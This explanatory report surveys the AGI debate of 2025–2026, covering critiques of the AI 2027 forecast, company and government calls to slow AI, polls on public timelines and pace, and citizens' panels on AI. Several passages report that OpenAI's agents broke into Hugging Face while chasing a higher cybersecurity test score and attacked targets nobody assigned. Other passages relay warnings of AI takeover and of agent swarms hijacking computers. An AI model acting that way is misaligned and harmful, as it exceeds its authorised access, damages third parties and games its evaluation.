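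Steve Newman thought the AI 2027 scenario moved too fast. AI 2027 estimated that reaching full superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research at the ordinary human pace, but about a year if AIs did the research. Newman objected that this requires AI to speed up every part of the work by a similar amount. He applied Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI made 99% of the work 250 times faster but did not speed up the other 1%, the whole job would go only about 72 times faster.

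The authors endorsed Ryan Greenblatt's reply to Newman. Greenblatt argued that by that point in the story, AI is better than the best human researchers at everything, so no part of the work has to wait for a person. He conceded that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a serious bottleneck, but guessed that AI would get around it by choosing much better experiments.

Peter Johnson criticised the timeline model because its predicted date barely depended on how capable AI was at the start. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling, with the first doubling taking five months and each later one taking 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings, however many there are, would then finish within 50 months. Johnson said that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI in a few years. The authors admitted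 they had built this part of the model in a "quick-and-dirty" way and agreed to make its influence clearer. They said they had relied more on a second method, which the problem affected much less.

Other critics thought outside events would slow AI development. A writer called Yitzi published an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the rapid phase until the next decade. The authors replied that they had left out each shock because it was individually unlikely, but that at least one would probably happen. If three independent shocks each had a 30% chance, for example, the chance of at least one would be about 66%. The likelihood of such a shock is partly why their median date was later than 2027.

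Azeem Azhar pointed out that US tariffs could add 15 to 17% to the cost of an advanced data centre. The forecasters answered that the computing power used for the largest models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17% rise in cost would cause a delay of roughly six weeks, so the tariffs alone change the forecast little.

One forecast was that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 poll. The presenter of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought this underestimated how angry people would be about AI that could hack by itself. The forecasters stood by the number, partly because they expected AI's most frightening abilities to stay secret. That reason is weaker now, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, and the public knew about it the same month. The 4% could still prove right, since few people name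 any one issue in that poll.

The scenario has done better on the speed of research so far. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers several months ahead of the scenario. But a twofold speed-up is far short of 250-fold, and Newman's bottlenecks could still appear in between.

This exchange was closer to deliberation than any of the open letters, because people gave detailed reasons and the authors conceded some points. But the participants were self-selected, and most of the people the authors answered were already professional commentators or AI specialists. JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario, but no policy followed directly from it.

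### Congress and the call for a ban

Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu took part in a meeting on AGI in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that works on science and security, organised it with the Future of Life Institute, which also paid for it. According to the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), the experts who spoke couldn't agree on what AGI was. One described it as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, another as a "deception machine" that would leave governments and armies in a fog, and a third as AI that automates AI research.

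Like Toby Ord, the participants concluded that not knowing when AGI will arrive is a reason to prepare early. They favoured "no-regrets" measures that would be useful on any timeline. The Federation suggested defining AI by what it can do, such as automating research, and creating a federal coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. These were the Federation's own options, and participants had not necessarily endorsed them. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This probably made the discussion franker, but it also means voters can't tell from the published account what their representatives said about AGI.

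The following month, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The signatories wanted the ban to last until the public strongly supported building superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. They included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Unlike the two statements of 2023, this one would have given the public something close to a veto. The institute published an opinion poll alongside the statement, but the signatories didn't say who would judge whether public support was strong enough.

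### The companies ask for a brake

The breach at Hugging Face brought many more AI company employees into the debate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that OpenAI's agents caused the breach while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask for a pause.

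Some signatories were much more alarmed than the letter's text suggests. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter, but Semafor reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that a few institutions should not keep superintelligence to themselves. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes this as a conflict over what the main danger is. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia mainly fear that a small group will control AI, while Amodei and his allies fear that powerful AI will spread faster than anyone can contain it.

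The US government championed deregulation in public, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fear of cyberattacks had already forced officials to improvise regulation twice that summer, over new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

People also talked less about AGI and more about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better successor without human involvement. This avoids some of the trouble with defining AGI, because a company can measure how much of its research AI is doing. But the term is also used in a weaker sense. In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen", meaning that AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. No company has reported AI doing this alone.

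### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had changed his mind about a slowdown because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer and because the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He worried that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a warning about one kind of accident, not a forecast of AGI, and it assumes that the agents become more capable but no better behaved.

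He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have; companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress; and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable answer to the technical question, but it leaves out the time a pause could have given governments and the public to prepare. He now acknowledges that benefit, writing that society must have a say and that more time for "public deliberations" would surely be good. But he treats public deliberation as a benefit of slowing down,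 and none of his three steps would set it up.

Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. In a later post, he wrote that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Sam Altman urges caution on AI*). Musk wrote "Dario is right", but he also rents data centre capacity to Anthropic (International Business Times, *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*), so he wasn't an entirely independent voice.

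Others suspected a commercial motive. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, said that a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competitors and that talk of danger was good publicity before they sold shares. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI that because they were the frontier, the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Both remarks appear in Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. Sacks's point is awkward for the two companies, though other developers could continue even if both stopped.

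Trump first said he might accept some guardrails but wanted to stay ahead of China, because "whoever wins AI wins". By Monday 14 September he was calling efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy". Chinese officials objected to a different part of Amodei's essay, his call to keep advanced chips out of China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who accused Amodei of "fearmongering", and a state newspaper that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei was also asking for China's cooperation, but Beijing focused on his aim of preserving America's lead.

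Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Olson (2026) reports that five days later, leading AI scientists said the "window for action may close" if AI begins to improve itself. On 5 October, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk. Its witnesses came from the AI companies or had recently left them, so local politicians also heard largely from insiders.

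By the end of September, the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Trump had also signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. Within about two weeks, Trump had gone from denouncing the campaign to accepting a weak version of its easiest demand. The essay was not the only cause, since more incidents had come to light in the meantime.

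### Burnham's warning

METR's report in early November prompted some experts to give very short timelines. Zvi Mowshowitz relays a warning from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano called for a pause.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He had asked the AI Security Institute to publish a letter briefing him on the risks. In the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the institute's directors said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them.

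Neither Burnham nor the directors gave a date for AGI. The closest they came was a warning, summarised by Inc. Russia, that using AI to build AI could significantly speed up progress as early as 2027. The directors also listed possible obstacles, including shortages of computing power and training data, and AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results.

*Burnham: AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'* (Self, 2026) quotes a government body telling Prime Minister Burnham that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". Ord's case for planning early rests on the same premise.

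Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree on four principles: human control of AI, openness about its risks, independent checks, and using AI for good while keeping it out of the wrong hands. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* calls the planned agreement the "Manchester Compact". Burnham also announced an AI cabinet committee, which he will chair.

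Leaders would sign the compact in November 2027, which may be too late for the danger Burnham described, since the acceleration could be well under way by then. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he accepted that the world couldn't wait for the summit. He will also need US support, but the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

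Amodei published his second essay the same day, two days after Burnham had spoken to him by phone or in person about the risks. He again rejected a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", but he now wanted binding law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, not just when they released it.
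2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before a company could use it to help build its successors, except for safety work.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that companies could not cross without matching improvements in safety.

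Amodei suggests that the American government's AI standards centre could set those thresholds. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre would need far more money to oversee several of the world's richest companies.

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted its own waiting period. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that this period is only 14 days. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic's idea of good practice is still "woefully inadequate" and that its example encourages other companies to race.

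Nvidia had become part of the argument by early December, when Huang testified to the US Congress. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that, according to reports of the hearing, Huang mostly said he did not know or could not remember.

### Whose debate has it been?

Almost all of this is advocacy or statements by prominent people. None of the organisers in the table convened a mini-public. A small network did much of the organising. The Future of Life Institute sent people to the 2017 workshop, published two of the three open letters from before 2026 and paid for the meeting in the Capitol. It is entitled to campaign, but the agenda has reflected its concerns more than it would have under a neutral organiser.

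Company leaders have been even more prominent since the summer of 2026. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before his statement and planned to speak to Altman. These men compete to build the systems they warn about, and the policies they recommend would shape their own markets. Burry's suspicion is therefore fair, but their warnings may still be true. The evidence on their motives is mixed. Delaying a model costs money, and Altman postponed selling OpenAI's shares to the public. But Anthropic released new frontier models in November, and its share price rose on the day it announced the delay.

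The best defence of AI companies' role in the debate is that they know things nobody else does, and the public would have known much less if they had kept quiet. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research. She concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Outsiders could not have measured this without Anthropic's cooperation. The AI Security Institute also relied on company data, including OpenAI figures according to which its average researcher directed AI work equivalent to almost six eight-hour days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

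But AI companies also decide how much of the evidence the public sees. The institute's directors cautioned that many of the institute's figures came from the developers' own assessments, and that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. Giving independent evaluators a legal right to publish would address this problem better than excluding the companies from the debate.

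Inside knowledge also does little to settle questions of value, such as how much risk everyone else should accept. The plans so far give the public only a small role in those questions. Burnham's principles would require developers to tell people about the risks, and Amodei's proposed law would give powers to regulators and evaluators. Neither includes consulting a representative group of citizens on how fast AI development should go.

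## What do people expect, and do shorter timelines change what they want?

Results about AGI vary even more across surveys of the public than across surveys of researchers. In 2023, the typical American who expected AGI at all thought it was two years away. In 2024, most people in Sweden thought AI would never be able to do every job. Much of that gap comes from how the researchers asked the question and how they handled answers of "never".

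### Two years, or never

The American figure comes from the AIMS survey series, described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025). In mid-2023, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues asked 1,099 adults to guess how many years away several kinds of AI were. Respondents could give a number, or say that the AI already existed or never would. Leaving out the "never" answers, the median was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

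These answers seem inconsistent, since an AI can hardly do most intellectual work as well as people three years before it reaches human level. The definitions respondents saw covered robots, AIs and large language models, but not AGI, so many people were probably guessing what the term meant. Anyone who took it to mean "an AI that can do lots of different things" could reasonably have thought ChatGPT was close to being AGI.

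Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in Sweden to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. They asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and then asked those who said yes when this would happen. Of those who answered, 71.6% said it would not happen, and the researchers recorded them as "never". About 12% expected it within ten years, according to the paper's text, although the figures in its table add up to 13%.

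In the survey by Fors Connolly and colleagues, about 28% of respondents expected machines that could do every job, and nearly half of that group expected them within ten years. The median answer among all respondents was "never". If the researchers had dropped the "never" answers, as the AIMS researchers did, the median would have been just over ten years.

The way a question is asked also affects how many people say "never". The AIMS researchers asked another sample of Americans in 2023 about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. When they asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 24% said no and 38% weren't sure. When they asked the same people how many years away it was, without offering "not sure", only 10% said it would never happen. People who have no real forecast seem to give a number when asked for one.

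That still leaves a gap between two years and ten. The Swedes were thinking about every job, including plumbing and nursing, while the Americans were thinking about an undefined "AGI". Researchers' own forecasts moved by 69 years when the question changed from tasks to occupations, and Fors Connolly and colleagues suggest that their wording made respondents more sceptical in the same way. Some of their respondents' answers are also hard to reconcile, since more people expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34%) than machines that could do all jobs (28%). Someone could hold both views if they thought a superintelligence would still be bad at some jobs, such as plumbing, but it seems more likely that people responded to each phrase separately.

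Americans were still giving early dates in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. The institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, wrongly calls 49% a majority. The pollster, Bryson Gillette, interviewed 2,000 adults in the week to 5 October 2025 (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). In 2023, Americans had put AGI two years away. Those two years had passed by the time of this poll, yet about half still expected something similar within two years. The definitions differ, but people may say "two years" simply to mean "soon".

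It also isn't clear how these dates fit with what people think of current AI. Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and 2026 whether AI was better or worse than people at various tasks. The share who thought it was worse fell by seven points for driving a car and six for giving financial advice. But Americans still rated AI below people on every task Gallup asked about in both years.

### An experiment with three dates

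The most direct evidence on whether shorter timelines change what people want comes from an experiment by two political scientists, reported in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025). In March 2024, they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that "transformative AI" could replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses. The year given was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group, the control, saw no timeline.

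Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were in those estimates. They also rated their worry about job loss and gave their views on policies such as a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation and public money for retraining. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary by Menon's university, also lists more funding for AI research among the policies.

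Shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about job loss or more supportive of a basic income, limits on automation or retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found slightly more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in the policies people wanted.

The 2060 group produced the strangest result. UC Merced reports that only the most distant forecast significantly raised worry about job loss when compared with the control group on its own. (The same summary also claims that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to square with this or with the published abstract.)

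That does not show that distant forecasts worry people more than near ones. To show that, Menon and Zhang would need a significant difference between the 2060 and 2026 groups, because an effect can be statistically significant in one group and narrowly miss significance in another even when the two groups barely differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 2060 text raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, and the 2026 text raised it by 0.09. With groups of this size, the first effect would be significant and the second would not, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

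### How small an effect could the experiment miss?

A null result is only as informative as the experiment is sensitive. With 2,440 people in four equal groups, each group has about 610. The standard error of the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, is then

√(1/610 + 1/610) ≈ 0.057.

By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For that, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

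2.8 × 0.057 ≈ 0.16 standard deviations.

On a yes-or-no question that splits people roughly in half, 0.16 standard deviations is about eight percentage points. If a forecast of 2026 really raised support for a basic income from 50% to 58%, Menon and Zhang would probably have detected the change. If it raised support only to 54%, an experiment of this size would miss the change about seven times in ten. Combining the three forecast groups lowers the threshold for detecting a difference from the control group to about 0.13 standard deviations, but it cannot show whether the date matters.

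This rough calculation leaves out survey weights, which would make the experiment less sensitive, and statistical adjustments, which might make it more sensitive. It suggests that the experiment can rule out a large swing in public opinion in response to a short text, but not a shift of a few points, which could still decide a close vote.

### Why the date made so little difference

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, the psychological theory that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones in concrete detail. If that carries over to AI, job losses in 2026 should feel more real than job losses in 2060, and people should want more done about them. The results do not fit that prediction. Menon and Zhang point to other research in which making people feel closer to a risk did not necessarily increase support for policies to reduce it.

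Another possibility is that participants didn't believe the early dates. In March 2024, a forecast of 2026 meant that AI could be replacing teachers and nurses in less than three years. According to UC Merced, the researchers thought 2060 might have worried people more because it was more credible. This is plausible, and disbelief could have offset any extra worry caused by a closer date, but the experiment did not test whether participants found the forecasts credible.

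UC Merced reports that the texts had no meaningful effect on when participants expected job losses. If so, the experiment mostly shows that a few sentences don't shift people's timelines, and it is much weaker evidence about what people would want if their timelines did shift. A citizens' panel that offered better evidence and a chance to question experts might still change what people want. If participants had believed the forecast and not cared about the date, a panel could spend its time on something other than timelines.

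Another, less psychological explanation is that retraining and a basic income might be worth having whether AI takes people's jobs in 2030 or 2060, so people who already supported them, or thought them a waste of money, had little reason to change their minds after reading the text. Menon and Zhang do not report on the policies whose value depends most on the date, such as a pause in frontier AI development. A repeat of the experiment should include them. It would also be useful to know whether people find a two-year forecast easier to believe after METR's report and Burnham's warning than they did in early 2024.

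### Too fast, slow down or stop

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, with 12% choosing to stop. About a week later, Quinnipiac University pollsters found 30% in favour of stopping. Both polls are in Hendrix (2026), *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, which compiles five national polls from that year.

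| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI "is moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace" | 59% too quickly, 33% right pace, 6% too slowly |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US AI companies should do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development" | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
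| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether US companies should stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep to the current pace or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% current pace, 5% faster |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is "developing too fast", "not developing fast enough" or developing at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
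| The Economist and YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

Quinnipiac's wording makes stopping easier to support. It limits the stop to "powerful" systems and to the time needed to check their safety, and it implies that nobody has checked yet. CBS News asked about AI research and development in general, which would include the medical discoveries its respondents hoped for. The pollsters also used different methods to reach people, and AI was constantly in the news that month, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

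The AIMS survey gives cleaner evidence of how wording can affect answers, because the same people answered several versions. In mid-2023, 49% said that AI development was too fast, but 71% agreed with the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development." At least a fifth of the sample therefore supported slowing AI down without saying that it was too fast. People tend to agree with survey statements, and the question about pace also let them answer "It's fine" or "Not sure."

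The gap between Democrats and Republicans also depends on the question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In the CBS News poll, 68% of Democrats but only 41% of Republicans said companies should slow down or stop. Some Republicans may think AI is moving too fast and still not want companies to hold back, perhaps because of China. Labow also reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one.

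### A choice put to six countries

The firm Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for the news site Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, the main choice was between saying that AI was already good enough and its development should pause to reduce the risks, and saying that development should continue because of the "significant benefits" to come. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, with the US, Canada, France and Spain in between. Between 30% and 40% wanted to continue.

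Support for a pause passed 50% only in Britain, and by less than the margin of error, although Digi24 calls this a majority. The question also ties each option to a reason, so a person who wants a pause but doesn't think AI is good enough yet has no option that fits.

More than half of respondents in every country surveyed said there was at least a "moderate" risk of AI destroying humanity. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* (Loupia, 2026) gives the French figure as 62.3%, and *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) gives the American one as about two-thirds. These totals include the 12% who, on average, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and the roughly 26% who chose "moderate", a natural answer for someone who has never thought about it much.

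Respondents in several of the countries were also more likely than not to accept falling behind other nations if it meant developing AI more responsibly. But most Americans in the CBS News poll thought the US had to develop AI faster than China. In the same poll, 55% wanted companies to slow down or stop, so some people must have held both views.

The Politico poll covered only wealthy Western countries, so it is a poor guide to opinion outside the West. Gallup found that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries where it asked (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*), though people can like AI and still want companies to develop it more slowly.

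### Worried, but not voting on it

People who fear that AI could end humanity don't necessarily treat it as a political priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 American registered voters in late May and early June 2026. In it, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Among those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten did not name AI.

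A voter may care about AI and still care more about rent and medical bills, so "don't care" is too strong. The limit of two issues also lowers the figure. According to GZERO Media (2026), over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) found a similar pattern in September, after the summer's incidents. Half of the registered voters polled said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among the 13 issues they could choose from. An organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician who had campaigned for AI regulation, paid for the poll and had no obvious reason to want AI to come last.

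This may help explain Menon and Zhang's result. If someone can think AI will probably cause human extinction and still not rank it among their top two issues, an earlier forecast date for job losses seems unlikely to change their politics much.

### Did the summer of 2026 change minds?

The polls in the table are weak evidence that alarm rose over the year, because they asked different questions. The share of voters saying "too quickly" was 59% in January and 71% in October, but Fox News asked about the use of AI, which may bring to mind chatbots at work, while The Economist asked whether AI was advancing too quickly. For the same reason, it would be rash to conclude that people had calmed down since 2023, when 48% of Americans in the AIMS survey agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, compared with 27% in Jain's poll three years later.

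Repeated questions are a better guide, but there are few of them. The Economist and YouGov also polled Americans in the spring. *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) reported the result in May, and the figure was the same in October. If the wording was also the same, the summer's incidents and the warnings that followed made no visible difference. But the October figure covers only registered voters, and because each poll has a margin of error of about three and a half points, the polls could miss a change of up to about five points.

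The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a better design, because 1,241 people answered in both February–March and June–July. The first four columns below compare the full samples, and the last compares only the people who answered both times.

| Annenberg question | Feb–Mar | Jun–Jul | Change, with 95% interval | Change among people in both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
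| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) | +3.4 |
| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) | −1.4 |
| Would oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) | +12.5 |

Only the change on data centres is clearly more than chance. It shows that opinion about AI can move quickly on a specific, nearby issue even while general views stay much the same. However, Annenberg finished its second round on 19 July, before AI companies had disclosed most of the summer's incidents. That round can serve as a baseline for measuring their effect if the same people are surveyed again.

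Opinion had been getting worse long before the summer. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Some of the increase may have come from people making up their minds, since the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% over the same period. In the March poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 8% said it was slower.

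YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing concern in Britain during a series of warnings about AI. Opinion may have moved more there than in America. But even a clear rise would not show whether people were reacting to the incidents themselves or to company leaders and politicians talking about them.

### Opinions that nobody has argued with

Many of the people who answer these polls know little about AI. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 53% of adults said they knew only some or hardly anything about it. Those who said they knew a great deal were more likely to be very concerned (50%) than those who said they knew hardly anything (31%). Learning about AI might make people more worried, or worried people might just read more about it.

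The Swedish study, if anything, suggests the opposite. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were more likely to be optimists than sceptics about its effects. Among respondents who expected an uncontrollable superintelligence, those who rated their knowledge highly tended to expect it slightly later. Neither study gave participants new information, so neither can show what a well-briefed public would think.

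Anthis and colleagues did test one kind of counterargument. They found 69% in favour of a six-month pause when the question gave the case for it, and 66% when the question was framed from the critics' side. Support for a pause may be fairly robust, or respondents may have skimmed the introduction and answered the part about slowing AI down. Either way, the test was mild, because respondents read only a sentence or two from the critics and did not have to question an expert or explain to a seriously ill person why a medical discovery should wait.

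A deliberative poll is meant to test people's views harder than an ordinary poll does. It would be particularly useful with Americans who want AI companies to slow down and also want to stay ahead of China. An ordinary poll can simply record both answers, but people in a discussion would have to choose between them or explain how the country could do both.

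## How have citizens' panels on AI worked, and what did they recommend?

Citizens' panels on AI have tended to recommend human control over important decisions, clear notice when someone is dealing with a machine, and new public bodies to oversee AI. Choosing citizens by lottery to make public decisions goes back to ancient Athens, and Kyi and colleagues date its revival to the 2010s.

| Process | People who deliberated | Subject |
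|---|---|---|
| UK People's Panel on AI, November 2023 | 11 | The debates around the first international AI safety summit |
| Belgium, February to April 2024 | 60 | The European Union's policy on AI |
| Taiwan, March 2024 | About 450 | False information and scam advertising online |
| United States (Stanford), October 2025 | 202, plus 52 from Colorado | A Colorado law on AI that makes decisions about people |
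| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 | AI in general |
| Snohomish County, Washington, May and June 2026 | 29 | The county government's own use of AI |

The Swiss and Snohomish assemblies left the fullest records of how a citizens' panel works day to day and where an organiser can influence the result.

### Setting the question

The organiser first decides what to ask the panel (the "remit"). This may be the easiest step to bias, because members rarely make much progress on a subject the organiser has ruled out.

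Snohomish County, which includes some of Seattle's suburbs, has about 870,000 people. Local reporters had found that city officials in the area were using ChatGPT to write speeches, draft policy and answer residents' emails. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), the county council wanted advice on whether and how its own government should use AI. But the county already had AI tools that read licence plates and helped emergency operators decide what to ask callers. When panel members saw the list of these tools, one wondered aloud why the panel was there. Another, Hillary Moralez, had hoped to "stop everything" and came to accept that this was "completely not an option".

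Jillian Youngblood directs Civic Genius, the non-profit that ran the assembly. In January, she had said members would "start with a blank page" (HeraldNet, *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, 2026). Jessica Rhodes, a member who works at an elementary school, found the process less open than that. She wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres and said the facilitators kept telling the group to get back to the point. Youngblood defended this by saying the council had asked a specific question and the assembly had to answer it (Sanford, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, 2026). Rhodes and a few others wrote their environmental proposals in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix.

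Youngblood also told KNKX that the facilitators wanted to focus on what the county controls directly. That argument is weaker, because the county could act on data centres, which some members wanted to discuss. Less than three weeks after the final session, the council halted data centre development for at least six months, according to Richmond (2026) in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*. There is no sign that the assembly caused the halt.

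The EPFL AI Center, part of the federal technology institute in Lausanne, ran the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva. These organisers, by contrast, set almost no question and let members choose their own issues. An open remit makes it harder to steer members away from a subject, but it probably gives more influence to whoever speaks first and makes the proposals vaguer.

This choice would be harder for a panel on AGI. The question "How should we prepare for AGI?" assumes that AGI is coming, and O'Sullivan criticizes the whole debate for making that assumption. "Should anyone build AGI?" avoids it, but may frustrate members of a local or national panel whose government can't enforce the answer.

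### Choosing the members

The Swiss organisers sent a short questionnaire on AI and an invitation to the assembly to 7,000 addresses that the Federal Statistical Office had picked at random. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 people answered the questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend all four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them.

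| | Answered the survey | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| Had a university-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Lived in the canton of Vaud, where EPFL is | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Placed themselves on the right (8 to 10 out of 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were better educated, less right-wing and more likely to live nearby than the people who answered the survey. A simple lottery would have reproduced those differences, so the organisers used a weighted one. They set targets for traits such as age, sex, education and politics, and adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group as close as possible to all the targets.

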